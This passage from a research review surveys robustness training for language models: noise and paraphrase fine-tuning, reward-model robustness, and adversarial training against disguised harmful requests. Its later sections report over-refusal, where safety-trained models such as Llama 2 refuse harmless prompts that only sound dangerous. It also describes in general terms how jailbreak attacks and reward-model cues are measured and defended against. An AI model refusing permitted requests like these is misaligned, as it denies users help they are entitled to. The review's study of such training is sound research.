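Before fine-tuning, the network's accuracy dropped to one half when 40% of the numbers in a test sequence were wrong. After fine-tuning at 50% corruption, its accuracy did not drop that far until 90% were wrong. Fine-tuning at 70% or 90% corruption led to lower clean accuracy and smaller gains in robustness than fine-tuning at 50%.

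One likely reason is that heavy corruption removes the evidence for the answer. To continue a sequence with a constant step, a model needs to see at least two of its numbers. The training sequences had 150 numbers, so at 90% corruption only 15 survive, and on average the second survivor is about the 19th number. Until then, the labels are correct but the network cannot work them out, so training rewards guessing. At 50% corruption, the second survivor is typically the fourth number, so the network has to guess far fewer labels.

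Garg and Beck also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on corrupted questions, and no single corruption rate was best. Fine-tuning helped most with questions about a given passage and with misspelled, replaced or missing words. It helped less on science and common-sense questions, and there was little to gain against irrelevant added sentences because they had hardly affected the model before fine-tuning. These gains are on corrupted inputs, so they do not show whether a large pretrained model would lose clean accuracy as steeply as the small network did.

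In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured clean accuracy in larger models. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to classify news articles (AG News) and film reviews (SST-2), once on clean text and once with random characters in some of the training inputs. Each cell gives accuracy after clean training, then after noisy training.

| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters replaced | 30% of characters replaced |
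|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AG News | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7B, AG News | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7B, SST-2 | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Clean accuracy fell by three or four points in two of the four cases, although Tao and colleagues conclude that noisy training preserved it. In those two cases, the models trained on noise also did worse on lightly corrupted text and did better only on the most heavily corrupted text. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since accuracy sometimes rises by two points when the noise increases.

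The training settings can matter more than the noise. In a separate experiment, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of a trained model on noisy text, and its accuracy on the final task fell to near zero, evidently because the high learning rate overwrote what the model had learned. With a learning rate a tenth as high, the model kept its clean accuracy, but its robustness improved only slightly.

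Their work also shows that corruption rates are comparable only for the same kind of corruption. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Deleting a word removes only its tokens, but replacing one character can split a word into several unrelated pieces. Replacing 10% of characters altered the token sequence six to ten times as much as deleting 10% of words. Training at "10% noise" may therefore involve a mild or severe adversary, depending on the kind of noise.

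Naturally noisy text seems to do less harm. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to find and classify events in Bangla news. Adding 3,705 sentences from automatic speech transcripts to 4,504 clean ones lowered one model's F1 on clean text, averaged over 40 event types, from 68.9 to 68.8 and raised the others' by 0.6 to 7.4 points. But the transcripts were new sentences that annotators had labelled separately, so the models also had 82% more training data, which could hide harm from the noise. The four BERT-type models gained 11 to 12 points on speech transcripts and at most 2.2 on simulated typing errors.

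### Strength, share and weight

A training recipe can demand more robustness by changing each text more, by altering more of the texts, or by giving the altered texts more weight in the loss. For small changes these are nearly interchangeable. Let $w$ be the fraction of the total training loss that comes from altered inputs, which grows with both their number and their weight. If $\delta$ is the most damaging embedding perturbation of length $\epsilon$, then

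$$(1-w)\,\ell(x) + w\,\ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + w\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|$$

Only the product $w\epsilon$ matters here, so doubling the number of altered texts has the same effect as doubling the size of each change. The approximation fails for large changes. A model can learn nothing more from a text that has lost the words that determine its label, whereas many mildly altered texts may be harmless.

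Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, trained BERT on SST-2 with embedding perturbations of increasing size, varying nothing else. As the perturbations grew, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, until training failed to converge. They argue that earlier studies found no trade-off on text because those studies used small perturbations.

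They also compared PGD, which uses only the final perturbation, with FreeLB, which averages over the perturbations from all steps. They calculated that with $k$ steps, the adversarial part of the loss has a weight of $k$ in PGD and $(k+1)/2$ in FreeLB, or 5 and 3 for a five-step search. Equally, one could say that FreeLB's average perturbation is smaller. The table gives BERT's results in per cent. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

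| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PGD | Clean, FreeLB | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, PGD | TextFooler, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 8.1 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| IMDb | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| AG News | 91.9 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 20.5 | 37.2 | 32.3 |

PGD lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets. Its clean accuracy was below FreeLB's on each, but it was more robust than FreeLB on only two. A version of PGD had raised clean accuracy in the experiments of Altinisik and colleagues, but that version kept the ordinary loss alongside the adversarial one and limited perturbations to a very small size, so its adversarial training was weaker in both respects.

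Zhu and colleagues then added training texts that TextFooler had altered. With their own variant of PGD, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 rose from 16.1% to 52.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 92.7%. The extra texts showed which substitutes the attacker would use, and training against a known attack hurt clean accuracy less than training against perturbations in every direction.

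In the clearest test of weight on text, Jia and colleagues kept the set of allowed synonyms fixed and varied the weight on the worst-case bound from 0.01 to 1, where the ordinary loss disappears. Within this range, they could trade some clean accuracy for much higher robust accuracy, as TRADES does on photographs. Weight seems to matter less when the changes are mild. In the voice-assistant study by Einolghozati and colleagues, giving the back-translated commands full weight lowered accuracy by less than a point.

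The share of altered texts has the weakest link to the loss in clean accuracy. Yoo and Qi varied the share of IMDb reviews that A2T attacked and found that it hardly affected the results. A larger share did not reliably make BERT more robust either. Jia and colleagues added between 1 and 64 random variants per review, which raises the share of altered texts without making any one variant harder. At 64, the originals made up less than 2% of the training set, but the model was still far less robust than one trained on bounds.

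The share of training examples that are altered can matter when the adversary is strong. In image experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, leaving half of each batch unaltered recovered some of the lost clean accuracy. In text studies, the drop in clean accuracy is linked most firmly to the strength of the changes and next to their weight, while the share has mattered little when the changes were mild. The share may still have contributed to the steep losses in Garg and Beck's small network, because every sequence in its fine-tuning data was corrupted. Fine-tuning at 90% corruption with clean sequences mixed in would show how much it contributed.

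## Do large language models lose quality when trained to withstand rewording?

Large language models usually keep or improve their average accuracy when researchers train them to withstand rewording. But most of the studies don't report accuracy on the original wording separately, so a small loss there could go unnoticed. The clearest loss is in reward models, which score answers during the training of other language models.

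### How sensitive the models are

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the prompts of standard tests in ways that should leave the correct answers unchanged. They ran eight models on six multiple-choice tests. For each kind of change, they took the version that did the most harm and averaged the fall in accuracy over the tests. The table gives five of the models, with falls in percentage points:

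| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowers most models' scores by about a point or less. GPT-5 loses more, but it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with full reasoning. Both commercial models are from 2025, so newer ones may be less sensitive to rewording. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may make a question easier by rewriting it in more standard language. Rewording by real users could therefore lower scores more.

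As in the tests by Faghih and colleagues, a small average fall can hide many changed answers. Romanou and colleagues measure these by splitting the variance of a model's results, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{question}]\big)}_{\text{some questions are harder}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{question})\big]}_{\text{the same question changes outcome}}$$

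Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in only two of four. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125, or two thirds, from the wording. In the real tests, the share due to wording reached about half for some models. This is an upper limit because each prompt ran only once, so random changes in a model's answers may be counted as effects of wording.

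Paraphrases designed to cause errors are more harmful. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to a wrong answer. They tested GPT-5 on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 failed on 6.2% of these questions when given one paraphrase of each, and failed at least one of five paraphrases for 14.6%. On SimpleQuestions, a large set of factual questions, the figures were 9.9% and 26.0%.

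### How Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing works

Nobody can list every paraphrase of a prompt and train on the worst one, so Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, looked for a substitute in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text. They used RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each. The hidden state of the paraphrase that led to the worst answer tended to be further from the original request's than the hidden states of two paraphrases of the same request usually are from each other. This distance from the original correlated modestly (0.36) with the fall in answer quality.

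Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, shifts the hidden state directly and never writes a paraphrase. It resembles the embedding perturbations that raised clean accuracy in smaller models, but instead of the small change that raises the loss most, it looks for the largest shift $\delta$ that leaves the loss almost where it was:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$$

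$J_0$ is the loss on a reference answer without the shift, and $J_\delta$ is the loss with it. The idea is that a faithful paraphrase should leave the reference answer about as likely as before.

Fu and Barez enforce this limit through a penalty, whose weight is a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta, \lambda) = -\|\delta\| + \lambda\,\big(|J_\delta - J_0| - \epsilon\big)$$

Training then runs as follows.

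1. Take a request and its reference answer, and decide at random whether to use them for ordinary or adversarial training. In the ordinary case, update the model as usual and go on to the next request.
2. In the adversarial case, add a shift to the hidden state at one layer. Keep the model and $\lambda$ fixed, and change the shift so as to lower $\mathcal{L}$. This lengthens the shift unless the loss has moved too far.
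3. Keep the shift fixed and adjust $\lambda$. Raise it if the shift has increased the loss by more than $\epsilon$, and lower it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. This is the inner loop.
5. Freeze the shift and update the model's parameters to lower $J_\delta$. This is the outer loop.

The limit makes this a mild adversary, because the model trains on states in which the reference answer is still nearly as likely as before. But an unchanged loss does not prove that the meaning is unchanged, since a long shift could also move the hidden state in directions that hardly affect the output. Fu and Barez tried three values of $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.10. The shift grew steadily at each value, and making the limit stricter had little effect on the shift's length.

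### Results on original and worst-case wording

Fu and Barez fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on requests paired with highly rated answers. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with 10,000 paraphrased requests added, a consistency penalty on the same paraphrases, and an earlier method that shifts hidden states without the limit on the loss. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with GPT-4's. The win rate is the percentage probability that GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answer. The worst-case figure uses the lowest win rate among the wordings of each request.

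| Training | Llama, original | Llama, worst | Llama, average | Mistral, original | Mistral, worst | Mistral, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.06 | 1.44 | 15.39 | 7.85 | 0.01 | 12.62 |
| Paraphrase data | 11.47 | 1.77 | 13.75 | 9.67 | 1.64 | 12.38 |
| Consistency penalty | 10.78 | 3.09 | 11.64 | 8.68 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
| Shifts without the limit | 10.97 | 2.04 | 14.98 | 11.02 | 1.38 | 12.06 |
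| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 12.56 | 1.99 | 15.48 | 11.05 | 1.59 | 14.05 |

The results on Llama look like a trade-off. All four robust methods lowered the win rate on the original wording and raised the worst-case win rate, and the consistency penalty changed both the most. On Mistral, all four methods raised both win rates.

Neither pattern is firm, because the test has only 100 requests. Paraphrase data lowered Llama's original win rate by 3.6 points, but the margin of error for such a difference is up to 9.4 points if the errors are independent and 6.7 if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Llama's worst-case win rate rose from 1.44 to 1.77, a gain equal to a third of one request. In a further test of Llama-2-13B, which used only 40 requests, paraphrase data lowered the original win rate from 12.5 to 8.4, while Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing raised it to 13.3.

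Fu and Barez report two sets of figures for their own method on Llama-3-8B. In the main comparison, its original win rate is 12.56 and its worst-case rate is 1.99. In an experiment that removes parts of the method one at a time, the complete method scores 10.21 and 4.98. The two worst-case figures differ by about three points, which is more than the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning in the main comparison.

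The second experiment suggests that ordinary examples protect quality, as they did in the image experiments of Tsipras and colleagues. Without ordinary training steps, the original win rate was 5.0, about ten points below that of ordinary fine-tuning in the main comparison, and the worst-case rate was 0.3.

General benchmarks give steadier evidence. The table shows average accuracy on six of them, which cover factual knowledge, science questions and common sense:

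| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| Paraphrase data | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| Consistency penalty | 60.2% | 58.3% |
| Shifts without the limit | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 60.4% | 58.4% |

Only the unlimited shifts lowered the average by more than half a point. On Llama, nearly all of that loss came from an easy set of science questions, where accuracy fell from 80.3% to 62.8%. Accuracy on harder questions from the same source barely changed, which suggests a fault in the measurement on the easy set. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, all five versions of Llama scored between 4.6 and 4.7. The robust methods therefore left general ability almost unchanged, though their effect on the quality of answers to RobustAlpaca's requests is uncertain.

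### Training on many instructions

A prompt often contains a question and an instruction, such as "choose the correct letter". Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, vary only the instruction. They report that two instructions differing by one word led to accuracies of 86.3% and 66.9% on the same dataset. Their method has ten language models write about 400 instructions for each task, then switches to a randomly chosen instruction every few steps during fine-tuning.

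They compared this with fine-tuning on one fixed instruction and tested Llama-3-8B with 50 others. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the test instructions in per cent, with the standard deviation between instructions in brackets:

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | One human-written instruction | About 400 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (story endings) | 47.4 (9.8) | 92.4 (2.8) | 93.8 (0.7) |
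| PIQA (everyday physics) | 74.7 (6.2) | 77.9 (2.4) | 89.3 (0.6) |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 45.2 (11.8) | 78.2 (8.0) | 82.1 (0.8) |
| RACE, easier reading tests | 71.4 (7.3) | 79.9 (6.3) | 87.3 (2.2) |
| RACE, harder reading tests | 67.6 (6.8) | 81.1 (4.5) | 85.2 (1.7) |

Training on many instructions raised the average on every dataset and greatly reduced the spread. The figures for this method come from the best of several settings for each dataset, but its default setting gives almost the same overall average.

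The results don't include each model's score on the instruction used in single-instruction training, which would be the closest thing to clean accuracy here. The model trained only on that instruction may do as well as the others on it, or better. The results show only that it does worse on other instructions.

Wei and colleagues describe the training and test instructions as entirely distinct, but in their published examples for HellaSwag, PIQA and RACE, one of the test instructions repeats a training instruction word for word. A few repeats among 50 could not produce gains of this size, but they make the method look slightly more general than it is.

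### Training towards the majority answer

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't need correct labels. The model answers each training example in 4 to 15 prompt formats. If more than half of the formats lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the training label for all of them. Otherwise the example is left out. A second term in the loss pulls minority or less confident predictions towards the average of the most confident majority predictions.

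On 11 datasets, this training raised the average F1 score of Qwen2.5-3B from 47.5 to 56.5. Agreement, the chance that two formats lead to the same answer, rose by 11.6 points. Scores improved on nine datasets, although HellaSwag's 35-point rise accounts for more than a third of the total gain. Most of the improvement came from the majority label, since training on it without the second term raised F1 by 8.4 points and agreement by 11.7.

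Swarm distillation, an older method, pulls the predictions for different formats towards one another without taking a vote. It raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement. A consistency penalty like this one treats good and bad predictions alike, while the vote usually selects the better ones.

When the majority label is wrong, this training makes the model give wrong answers more consistently. The majority labels were least reliable on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On that dataset, Llama-3.2-3B's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, but its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Qwen's agreement also rose, but its F1 fell by only 1.5 points.

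None of the formats counts as the original wording, so the nearest substitute for a score on the original is the average over all formats, which rose on most datasets. Hejabi and colleagues used correct labels to choose which version of each trained model to keep, which would not be possible on a task without labels. The gains also carried over to other tasks, with training on one dataset raising the average F1 on the other in 74 of 80 pairs.

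### Training on reworded questions

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models to check their own answers against a rewording. The training examples tell the model to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase and verify that the same option is still correct. Choi tested each question in its original wording and in paraphrases by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The measure of consistency is based on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings, averaged over questions. Choi reports it on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts back to percentage points:

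| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
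| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Accuracy and consistency improved together in four of the six cases. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, and Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.3 points, more than the 3.8-point margin of error for 1,071 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop.

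The loss may still come from the test procedure. Choi gave the trained models a prompt that told them to paraphrase the problem first, while the untrained models got an ordinary prompt. A small model might make more arithmetic mistakes when it must also reword the problem.

Llama's gains in consistency are probably overstated as well. Choi kept only questions on which the untrained Llama succeeded reliably in one or two of the three wordings, and almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on these questions. The selection did not involve Mistral or Qwen, and their spread changed much less.

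The accuracies combine all three wordings, with no separate figure for the original wording after training. Before training, Llama's accuracy on a larger pool of general-knowledge questions was 78.5% in the original wording and 77.0% and 79.2% in the two paraphrases, so the combined figure should be a fair guide to accuracy in the original wording for those questions. In mathematics, however, accuracy was highest in the original wording, at 59.7% compared with 53.8% and 58.2% in the paraphrases.

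Yu and colleagues instead selected rewordings for their difficulty. They trained their paraphrasing model in two stages. In the first, they rewarded paraphrases that kept the meaning and differed from one another. In the second, they rewarded a paraphrase only if a small question-answering model also answered it incorrectly. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and any that failed received no reward.

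They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the resulting paraphrases of SimpleQuestions and tested it on eight new paraphrases per question, leaving out those whose meaning had changed. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning. They did not train on PopQA, a second set of factual questions.

| Questions and source of test paraphrases | Average over paraphrases | Right in every paraphrase | Right in at least one |
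|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, same paraphraser | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA, same paraphraser | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

The share of questions answered correctly in every paraphrase rose much faster than average accuracy. In the first row, it rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, but would have reached only about 7.6% if it had kept pace with the average. The gain was at least as large with DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, so the model did not just learn one paraphraser's style.

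The last column fell in every comparison. Part of this drop is expected, because a model whose answers vary less has fewer chances to be right by luck. But some questions that the model could once answer in at least one wording now get wrong answers in all of them. Yu and colleagues argue that the training helped the model use knowledge it already had and added little new knowledge.

Like Garg and Beck's tests of Llama-3-8B, these results omit accuracy on the original wording after fine-tuning. That accuracy probably did not fall much, since average accuracy over paraphrases rose by two to five points. However, this gain is measured against the model before any fine-tuning, so practice on factual questions, rather than the paraphrases, could explain some of it.

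### Reward models

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among several answers. Robustness matters especially for reward models, because a language model trained to earn high scores will exploit whatever wording the reward model happens to score highly.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The 28 kinds of change included paraphrases, typos and different ways of formatting the answer. The accuracy of leading reward models often fell by many points, and some changes pushed it below chance.

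Formatting is an accidental cue in RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the better answer always puts the result in a LaTeX box and the worse one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The format is therefore a real example of a useful but non-robust feature.

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues added a consistency penalty to its training:

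$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,(RM(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,\big(RM(x,y) - RM(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\,\big]$$

$RM(x,y)$ is the model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ is the score given in the training data, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of the answer. They set the weight $\alpha$ to 10. For comparison, they trained another model on the paraphrases as extra data, which replaces the second term with $(RM(x,\tilde y) - s)^2$. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the better answer:

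| Type of prompt | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, extra data | Clean, penalty | Altered, ordinary training | Altered, extra data | Altered, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

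The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and the extra data lowered it by 0.6 to 4.8. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts divided among the four types, so a two-point drop in one row could be due to chance. But both methods lowered accuracy in all four rows, and the penalty always lowered it more. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy more than the extra data did in the voice-assistant study by Einolghozati and colleagues, but here it gave higher accuracy than the extra data on altered inputs in every row.

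On safety prompts, the penalised model was less accurate than the ordinary one on both clean and altered inputs. It still counts as more robust under Wu and colleagues' measure, the difference between accuracy on clean and altered inputs, which shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points. They suggest that the lack of safety examples in the training data explains these results.

The penalty also did little to protect against paraphrases, even though the model was trained on them. On difficult chat prompts, paraphrasing lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.6 points and the penalised model's by 6.4. On reasoning prompts, the drops were 4.9 and 5.5 points. Since the penalised model also had lower clean accuracy, it probably ranked fewer paraphrased answers correctly than the ordinary model in both categories. Its advantage in these categories came from the other kinds of change.

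A heavier penalty, set by a larger $\alpha$, gave more robustness. Wu and colleagues tested several values of $\alpha$ by putting the better answer in front of the prompt and then telling the model to ignore it. Accuracy fell less as $\alpha$ rose, even though the training had included nothing like this change. The test does not measure how much clean accuracy models lose at each value of $\alpha$, so a lighter penalty might keep much of the robustness while losing less clean accuracy.

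Lower accuracy on the ordinary benchmark did not make the reward model less useful. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model pick one. Another language model compared the picks and preferred the penalised reward model's to the ordinary one's in up to 59% of cases. With 64 answers to choose from, a scoring error is more likely to determine which one is picked, so robustness can matter more there than a few points of benchmark accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy may also have depended on accidental cues that do not help in judging new answers.

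### Can ordinary training raise accuracy and consistency together?

Ordinary training provides some of the consistency that researchers seek through special training. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single instruction raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy from 61.2% to 81.9% and cut the spread between instructions from 8.4 points to 4.8. Fu and Barez further trained their ordinarily fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to prefer the better of two answers, a standard step in developing a chat model. Its win rate rose from 15.1 to 23.0 on the original wording and from 1.4 to 4.8 in the worst case. The worst-case gain exceeded that of any robust method in their main comparison, though it was measured on the same 100 requests.

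Larger models were also both more accurate and more consistent across wordings in Choi's mathematics tests of models not trained to withstand rewording. Accuracy rose from 73.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 86.3% for the 70-billion and 93.4% for the 405-billion version. The spread between wordings fell from 26 points to 12 and then to 7. The selection of questions made the smallest model look unusually inconsistent, but it does not explain the improvement from the middle to the largest model.

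The link between accuracy and consistency is partly arithmetic. If a model answers two wordings of each question and gets 75% of the answers right, up to half of the questions can have one right and one wrong answer. At 95% accuracy, at most a tenth can. Higher accuracy therefore leaves less room for inconsistency, whatever the model has learned about paraphrases.

Accuracy and robustness are linked loosely enough that special training can still improve robustness. The paraphrases of Yu and colleagues raised consistency well beyond what would be expected from the gain in accuracy, and fine-tuning on about 400 instructions cut the spread from 4.8 points to 1.2. A more capable model also doesn't always withstand superficial changes better. In the tests of Romanou and colleagues, adding extra characters around the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points, more than twice the drop for the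 4B version.

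## Does training against adversarial requests make language models refuse harmless ones?

Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests, even disguised ones, usually makes it also refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The share of these harmless requests it answers falls by anywhere from about one percentage point to more than fifty, while its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly change.

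In this setting, the altered inputs are harmful requests disguised to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give, and the clean inputs are ordinary requests that it should answer. A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust but useless, so a robustness figure means little without a measure of helpfulness.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could answer safely. Everyday requests seldom provoke it, so tests for it use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such prompts by hand for *XSTest*, including "Where can I buy a can of coke?", along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity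 to particular words.

The trade-off can appear without additional training. Adding a safety instruction to the model Mistral-7B made it comply with fewer unsafe prompts, but raised its rate of full refusals on safe ones from 0.8% to 9.6%.

XSTest is so small that, for two models that each answer about half of its safe prompts, the margin of error for the difference is nearly nine percentage points if the errors are independent. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger set of 80,000 prompts, *OR-Bench*, by having one language model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of the accepted prompts are harmful. The share is probably higher in their hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, because they selected prompts that several leading models had refused.

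Some prompts have no answer that is right for every sender. Cui and colleagues mention a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could send the same words, and no model could tell from the text which of them was asking. For such prompts, the conflict between helping harmless users and refusing harmful ones is part of the task, as in the artificial example of Tsipras and colleagues. But the question about coke is clearly harmless, so refusing it is a failure of training.

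### The usual training objective

Most methods combine a robust-refusal loss with a weighted term that preserves normal answers:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta}\, \ell_{\text{refuse}}(x+\delta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid b)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid b)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $\delta$ is the change most effective at preventing a refusal, and $b$ is an ordinary request. The first term is low when the model refuses despite the change. The second term compares the model's answers to ordinary requests with those of $\theta_0$, the model before this training. If $\lambda$ is zero, nothing in the objective discourages the model from refusing everything. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the model's behaviour closer to that of $\theta_0$, which preserves helpfulness but usually leaves the model easier to attack.

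### Distributional adversarial training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that earlier methods trained on too narrow a set of harmful requests. They had a second language model write many varied requests, then trained on perturbed embeddings of those requests. The table compares this method with perturbing only a fixed set of requests. "Attacked successfully" is the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of five attacks worked. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

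| Model and training | Attacked successfully | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, fixed requests | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, varied requests | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed requests | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, varied requests | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

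Both kinds of training made the models answer far fewer harmless prompts. But varied requests made Llama far more robust than fixed ones did, for the same loss of helpfulness. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated requests per type of harm from 1 to 16, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless prompts answered stayed near 40%. This fits the view that limited data makes the trade-off worse than necessary, although the added variety did not restore the lost helpfulness.

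Hu and colleagues also trained versions of Llama with different values of $\lambda$ and different numbers of attack steps. Versions that answered more of the harmless prompts were generally less robust. At every level of helpfulness, their method produced more robust models than the older methods they tested.

### Adversarial self-distillation

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) argue in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* that training on a fixed refusal mainly teaches a model how to begin its answer, so a model that has started to comply may be unable to switch to refusing. In their method, the model answers a disguised request while a frozen copy of it sees the plain request, which the copy normally refuses. If the model's answer is harmful, training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the copy's. A second term in the training loss keeps the model close to the copy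 on ordinary requests. After each round, they generate new attacks against the updated model.

| Rounds of training | Qwen2.5-14B, attacked successfully | Qwen2.5-14B, XSTest answered | Llama-3-8B, attacked successfully | Llama-3-8B, XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 70.0% | 93% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 22% | 25.6% | 34% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 14% | 31.2% | 23% | 56.8% |
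| 7 | – | – | 8% | 44.0% |

Robustness rose and helpfulness fell as training went on, although Qwen improved slightly on both between rounds 3 and 5. MMLU accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.2% for Qwen and from 63.8% to 63.3% for Llama.

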